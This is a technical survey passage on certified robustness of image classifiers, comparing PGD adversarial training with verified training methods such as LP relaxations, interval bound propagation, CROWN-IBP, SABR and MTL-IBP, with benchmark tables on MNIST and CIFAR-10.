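Mangal and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The attack uses PGD to look for a nearby input at which a different network in the cascade supplies the answer. These are some of the ℓ∞ results:

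| Images and ε | Network design | Best single network, certified | Cascade, reported as certified | Cascade, accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

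On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best single network has a valid guarantee on about 95% of images, whereas an attacker can fool a cascade on more than 80%.

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades. For 7 of them, all on MNIST, accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the cascade's best single network. These results do not support their claim that this almost always happens. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's certified accuracy, but this does not show that cascading helped, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

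The increase from 53.89% to 63.59% reported for a cascade of residual networks on CIFAR-10 is therefore not an increase in certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues could not attack that cascade because the released files contained only one of its networks, but its certificates rely on the same faulty rule. Only the single-network results from 2018 are valid.

Voting is a valid way to combine networks. If each network has one vote, only a network without a certificate can change its vote within ε, so in the worst case all the uncertified votes go to the strongest rival class. Mangal and colleagues therefore certify the winner only if its certified votes outnumber that rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified ones. For example, if three networks each certify 50 of 100 images, and two networks certify each of 75 images, the vote certifies all 75. The sets of images that real networks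 certify rarely overlap this way, and Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy by voting in practice.

### One verifier for both kinds of network

Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier at ε = 0.1 on two MNIST networks of the small design, one LP-trained and one PGD-trained. They limited the solver to 20 minutes per image.

| | LP-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
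| Clean accuracy | 98.11% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 95.89% | 95.90% |
| Images proved robust | 95.62% | 92.79% |
| Images misclassified or proved vulnerable | 4.38% | 4.21% |
| Images undecided at the time limit | 0% | 3.00% |
| Mean time per image | 3.5 seconds | 135.7 seconds |

The LP-trained network's true robust accuracy is 95.62%, and the PGD-trained network's lies between 92.79% and 95.79%. LP training could therefore be up to 2.8 points ahead or up to 0.2 points behind. The PGD-trained network is about one point more accurate on clean images. The comparison uses only one network per method, so differences this small could easily change if someone repeated the training.

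At this radius, the two methods are close under exact verification. A relaxed verifier can make the gap look much larger. For the smaller, fully connected networks that Salman and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1, solving the linear-programming relaxation exactly put the LP-trained network 44 points ahead of the PGD-trained one. Exact verification reduced that lead to at most 20 points, so the relaxation accounted for more than half of it.

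Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, tried a relaxation that considers several units together. A ReLU's output z is either zero or equal to its input ẑ, so the conditions

$$z(z-\hat z)=0,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z$$

describe it exactly. The relaxation replaces every product of two quantities, such as z² or x₁x₂, by a new unknown. It then requires the matrix of all these unknowns to be positive semidefinite, which real products always satisfy. The result is a semidefinite program.

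Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the same two hidden units as in the two-input example, whose inputs are ẑ₁ = x₁+x₂ and ẑ₂ = x₁−x₂. The squares of these inputs add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4ε². The triangle relaxation ignores this and lets each input range up to 2ε in size, regardless of the other. In the semidefinite program, if qᵢ is the quantity that stands for ẑᵢ², each output can be at most half of ẑᵢ + √qᵢ. Adding the two gives

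$$z_1+z_2 \;\le\; x_1+\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{q_1}+\sqrt{q_2}\right) \;\le\; \epsilon+\sqrt2\,\epsilon \;\approx\; 2.41\,\epsilon,$$

compared with 3ε for the triangles and a true maximum of 2ε. At the origin with ε = 0.2, the guaranteed margin is therefore 0.217, which lies between the LP bound of 0.1 and the exact value of 0.3. The certified radius rises from 0.233 to 0.29. For a single ReLU on its own, the triangle is the tighter of the two relaxations, so the benefit comes entirely from treating units jointly.

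Raghunathan and colleagues report that their semidefinite relaxation gave the first useful certificates for a moderately large PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Earlier certificates for such networks had covered only smaller radii, such as 0.05. The semidefinite relaxation was also tighter on LP-trained networks than the linear relaxation optimised in training, but only the PGD-trained networks went from almost no guarantee to a useful one.

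A relaxation can be tighter even if it treats each unit separately. The fast algorithm in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes each ReLU separately and did better than the best possible verifier based on the triangle relaxation.

### Why PGD-trained networks are hard to verify

Of the two networks above, the PGD-trained one has about four and a half times as many unstable units as the other. An exact verifier may have to try both states of each unstable unit. Most combinations never need checking, but the PGD-trained network still took almost 39 times as long to verify.

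The verifier can also save work by ruling out classes early. If a class's highest possible score within ε is below another class's lowest, the network can't predict that class for any perturbation within ε. Tjeng and colleagues could rule out an average of 6.6 of the ten classes per image in the LP-trained network, but only 3.1 in the PGD-trained one.

The two losses explain much of the difference. LP training favors stable units because the triangle relaxation adds no error for them. PGD training uses the loss at one perturbed input, which doesn't depend on whether a unit would switch elsewhere in the ball.

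The total number of units matters much less. The large LP-trained network has 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many as the small one, but only 312 of them were unstable on average, and verification took 46 seconds per image. Not every PGD-trained network is hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues also tested one with two hidden layers of 200 units, of which about 55 were unstable. They determined whether each test image was robust in 3.7 seconds on average and found a true robust accuracy of 90.26%. An earlier relaxed verifier had certified 84.59% for the same network.

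Training on a guaranteed bound does not always make a network easy to verify exactly. One network in the same tests, with a single hidden layer of 500 units, was trained on an older semidefinite bound. About 298 of its units were unstable, and the exact verifier could not rule out any classes. It took 312 seconds per image and only bounded the true robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. The semidefinite verifier certified 372 of the images on which the exact verifier ran out of time. The advantage of LP-trained networks therefore seems to come specifically from the triangle penalty.

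### Stronger attacks and newer results for PGD training

Exact verification is rarely practical for large CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, so researchers still judge them mainly by attacked accuracy. The standard test is now AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

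AutoAttack runs with fixed settings, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. It also prevents researchers from overstating robustness by choosing a weak attack.

PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark. That is almost five points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported against 20-step PGD, an easier test. Clean accuracy was about five points lower in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

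The benchmark was designed to compare methods under equal conditions, so the 50.49% is not a record. Larger networks and more training images can raise accuracy under attack much more than changing the training method on a fixed network does.

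## Can the two methods be combined?

The two methods can be combined, and at small radii the best certified networks now come from training losses that mix a PGD attack with a guaranteed bound. The LP bound is valid but too strict at large radii, while the loss at the PGD input is usually close to the true worst case but is not a guaranteed bound. Most hybrids replace the LP bound with a simpler and usually looser one, because networks trained on the simpler bound are often more robust.

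### Interval bound propagation

The looser bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that Wong and Kolter dismissed in 2018. It keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit and ignores the fact that different units depend on the same pixels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* writes it in terms of the centre μ and the radius r of each interval. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

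$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1},$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both limits, μ − r and μ + r. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes, while LP training needs separate bounds for every hidden unit. The training loss has the same form as the LP loss, with interval bounds on the margins.

In the two-input example at the origin, each ReLU's input lies between −2ε and 2ε, so each output lies between 0 and 2ε. The rival's score could then reach 4ε, which gives a margin of 0.7 − 4ε, compared with the LP bound of 0.7 − 3ε and the exact value of 0.7 − 2ε.

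Interval bounds can be loose even when no ReLU is unstable. At (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, both units stay active and the rival's score is 2x₁, which is at most 2.4. The LP bound is exact here, but IBP bounds each unit separately by 1.4 and gives 2.8.

IBP occasionally gives a tighter bound than Wong and Kolter's fixed slope. In the earlier variant where the correct class scores 0.7 + ReLU(x₁+x₂) and the rival scores zero, IBP gives the exact margin of 0.7, while the fixed slope gives only 0.5 at ε = 0.2.

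CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals to bound the input to each hidden ReLU and a linear relaxation, CROWN, to bound the final margins. CROWN has the same upper edge as the LP triangle, but its lower bound is either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ ẑ, whichever gives the smaller area. As training proceeds, CROWN-IBP usually shifts from this bound to the pure interval bound. Both are valid, so the training loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout.

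### The paradox of certified training

One would expect a tighter bound to train a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this by training the same networks with five relaxations. One of them, DeepZ, is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's. The table gives certified accuracy for four of their six test cases:

| Relaxation in training | MNIST 0.3, fully connected | MNIST 0.3, convolutional | SVHN 8/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
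|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0% | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 57.0% | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| LP (DeepZ) | 64.2% | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 57.3% | 70.2% | 23.4% | Out of memory |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 70.5% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |

IBP has the best result in every column, but it was by far the weakest verifier on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. There, the LP relaxation's certified accuracy, summed over a range of radii, was about four times IBP's.

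The hBox row is the most puzzling because training with hBox gave worse results than training with IBP. This relaxation treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but handles all the linear parts exactly, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best hBox network must therefore be at least as good as the best IBP network, which means the optimiser must have failed to find the good networks.

These experiments used the same relaxation for training and for certification, which could have distorted the comparison. But *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certified all networks with one exact verifier, and IBP still beat CROWN on small networks in all four standard settings.

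The paradox is strongest at large radii. At 2/255, Balauca and colleagues found that CROWN did better than IBP in ordinary training of a deeper CIFAR-10 network, with 53.16% certified accuracy against 45.36%. This fits the earlier finding that IBP did worse than linear relaxations at small ε on MNIST.

### Why a tighter bound can be harder to train on

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. The loss can jump (discontinuity) and bend in complicated ways (which they call sensitivity).

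Their smallest illustration is a network that computes 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is exactly 1. The lower bounds behave very differently:

- **IBP** gives 1 for every w, which is exact.
- **CROWN** gives 1 for w ≤ 0 but w for w > 0, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. The drop occurs because CROWN switches its lower line there.
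- **The LP bound with Wong and Kolter's slope** works out as (1 + w²)/2. It has no jump, but it dips to 0.5 at w = 0, although the true minimum never changes.

Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it cannot account for a jump. Dips create local optima where training can get stuck.

For LP training, the dips come from the slopes u/(u−l), whose numerators and denominators depend on the weights. Each further layer combines these ratios into more complicated ones. As the first layer's weights move along a line, the final LP bound is a ratio of two polynomials, while the IBP bound is piecewise linear. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree of these polynomials. This is a worst-case limit and does not show how much the loss actually bends.

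Jovanović and colleagues tested jumps more directly by loosening the interval bounds, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the limits changed. The version with jumps was always tighter. At one setting on MNIST, the constant version certified 80.0% of images, a version with few jumps 81.8%, and one with very many jumps 57.0%. These are averages over four runs, and the last varied widely between runs. So many jumps can outweigh the advantage of tighter bounds, but a few do no harm.

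The LP bound has no jumps, so the explanation for its poor results relies on sensitivity, which no comparable experiment tested. Jovanović and colleagues also modified existing relaxations to remove their faults, but improving one property often worsened another, and no modification beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and dips are the problem, removing them should help the tighter bounds. Balauca and colleagues replaced the training loss L(θ) by its average over random changes to the weights,

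$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta+\xi).$$

This average provably has no jumps and makes local optima shallower. If σ is too small, the noise leaves the bad optima in place, and if it is too large, the noise flattens the loss completely.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network. One of their methods estimates its gradient from the loss at pairs of opposite weight changes, θ + ξ and θ − ξ, without any backpropagation. With 256 samples per step, they obtained these certified accuracies on a small convolutional network:

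| Images and ε | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN outperformed IBP at both small radii but not at the large ones. Optimisation difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the paradox at small radii but only part of it at large ones. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need stronger regularisation, which IBP's looser bound provides. The smoothed runs also started from a PGD-trained network, which may account for some of the improvement.

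A faster method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. On the deeper CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91% and clean accuracy from 65.43% to 67.88%. CROWN is still too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that most recent work uses. Balauca and colleagues did not test Wong and Kolter's relaxation, so it is unknown whether smoothing would fix the problems with LP training.

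### Searching inside a relaxation

Balunović and Vechev combined the two methods directly in 2020. Their method uses the LP relaxation to pass the box of permitted images through the first few layers, which gives a region of possible hidden values. PGD then searches this region, instead of the pixels, for the hidden values that cause the highest loss, and training adjusts the later layers to resist them.

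The result depends on where we search. In the two-input example at ε = 0.2, the region before the ReLUs is exact, so a successful search finds the true worst-case margin of 0.3. After the ReLUs, the relaxed region contains outputs that no image produces, so a search there finds the LP value of 0.1.

The loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst hidden values, or higher, because some of those values are unreachable. A later method, TAPS, uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), the overestimate from IBP and the underestimate from PGD partly cancel.

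### Bounding a small box

SABR, which Müller and co-authors introduced in 2023, runs PGD on the pixels and then applies IBP to a small box around the input it finds. The box has radius λε and lies inside the full ε-ball, and training minimises the interval loss over it. SABR is the same as IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes PGD training as λ approaches 0.

Suppose PGD reaches the corner (0.2, 0.2) in the two-input example. With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.02, and its centre must move to (0.18, 0.18) to keep the whole box within the permitted range. The first ReLU's output is then at most 0.40 and the second's at most 0.04. The margin bound is 0.26, which is much closer to the true value of 0.3 than the −0.1 that IBP gives over the full ball.

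However, the bound covers only the small box. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.1, 0), both ReLUs are off throughout the box and SABR uses a margin of 0.7. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals by a constant factor before each ReLU, which weakens the bound further.

### Mixing the two losses

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and co-authors introduced in 2024, computes both losses over the full ball and takes a weighted average:

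$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

MTL-IBP belongs to a family called expressive losses, which can take any value between the attacked loss and the bound. The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so for each image some value of τ would make the training loss equal to it. Nobody knows that value in advance, and training uses a single τ for all images.

The losses for the two-input example at ε = 0.2, where the exact worst-case loss is 0.554, show how the methods compare:

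| Training loss | PGD finds the worst input | PGD gets stuck | Guaranteed upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.554 | 0.403 | No |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.403 | No |
| MTL-IBP, τ = 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.437 | No |
| LP | 0.644 | 0.644 | Yes |
| IBP | 0.744 | 0.744 | Yes |

When PGD succeeds, both hybrids come much closer to the truth than either bound does. When it fails, both underestimate the worst case.

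The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Mao and colleagues use MN-BaB, and Kaulen and colleagues use α,β-CROWN. Both verifiers use branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases only when a relaxed bound is inconclusive and then bounding each case again. Both studies generally limited verification to 1,000 seconds per image.

Hybrid networks depend heavily on exact verification. For a published MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a verifier that did no case splitting certified 51.35% of images, and exact verification raised this to 63.24%. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for this setting. A limit of 100 seconds would have cut that to 208 hours, and the same networks would have ranked best.

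### Accuracy in a uniform benchmark

Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with each method and tuned the settings systematically. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Training | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% / ≈0 | 99.43% / ≈0 | 88.67% / ≈0 | 78.71% / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87% / 98.26% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
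| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% / 98.21% | 98.48% / 93.90% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% |
| SABR | 99.08% / 98.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% / 98.37% | 98.74% / 93.90% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |

The zeros for PGD training mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. Tjeng and colleagues proved a much smaller PGD-trained MNIST network robust on 92.79% of images at ε = 0.1, so the zeros reflect how hard a large network is to verify more than how robust it is.

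The hybrids help most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where MTL-IBP beats IBP by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, the clean gain is about 6 points, and certified accuracy is almost the same.

At 8/255, all four methods that use bounds certify 11 to 14 points more than LP training did in 2018, when its best valid certified accuracy was 21.78%. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are about 10 points above LP training's 53.89%, but IBP and CROWN-IBP are only 2 to 3 points above it. A better verifier cannot explain the increase at 8/255, because exact verification showed that an LP-trained residual network had a true robust accuracy of at most 22.71% at that radius. Larger networks and better training procedures did contribute. Current IBP training rescales the initial weights and places batch normalisation before every ReLU, although batch normalisation had weakened the LP bound.

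In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best compromises between clean and certified accuracy, using the same type of network. These are some of the settings they found for CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy first:

| Training | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
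| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

With careful tuning, plain IBP comes within about 2 points of the hybrids' clean accuracy at 8/255 and matches their certified accuracy. Part of its improvement came from giving the loss on clean images more weight. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP reached the highest certified accuracy, 94.00%, though Kaulen and colleagues regard differences below half a point as insignificant.

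These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, Mao and colleagues found that six certified training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be zero. Another hybrid of the same kind may therefore not help much with those images.

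### The remaining gap to PGD training

The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed a great deal but is still wide on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the PGD-trained network led the LP-trained one by 59 points in the 2018 results and PGD training leads MTL-IBP by 24 points in the uniform benchmark. In that benchmark, the lead is about 10 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and less than 1 point on MNIST at either radius. De Palma also describes the clean accuracy of networks trained on bounds alone as poor, and that of the hybrids as better.

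Certified training no longer has to produce a less robust network than PGD training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 93.83% accuracy under attack, while MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 93.90%. The MTL-IBP network is therefore provably more robust on this test set, though only by a handful of images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 35.93%, only half a point above MTL-IBP's certified accuracy.

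That PGD baseline is weak, though. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% under attack with the same type of network, and the PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 50.49% with averaged weights and a different setup. If most of that robustness is real, adversarial training is still well ahead at this radius.

### Lipschitz constants of the combined methods

There is reason to expect IBP training to lower the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU never widens an interval, so the radii of the final scores are at most ε times the row sums of |W_L|⋯|W₁|, the product of the absolute weight matrices. The largest of these row sums also bounds the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant from above. In the two-input example this bound is 4, while the true constant is 2. Shrinking the weights lowers both the interval radii and the Lipschitz bound, but the network can also lower its loss by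 switching units off near the training images or by scaling up its scores. The hybrids should push less strongly toward small weights, since they apply IBP to a smaller box or count it less in the loss.

Mao and colleagues' main analysis does not test this prediction, because it measures other properties of the networks. One of them, propagation tightness, is the exact range of the outputs divided by the interval range, both computed after replacing the network near an image with a linear one. The exact range is proportional to the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, but the division removes the information about scale, so a steep network and a flat one can have the same tightness.

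Training at larger radii gave much higher tightness, which indicates stronger constraints on the weights. At small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero.

Mao and colleagues also estimated how many ReLUs switch on or off within the ε-ball. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, IBP training left about a third as many switching ReLUs as EDAC did. The IBP-trained network is therefore closer to linear around each image, but its slope there can still be steep.
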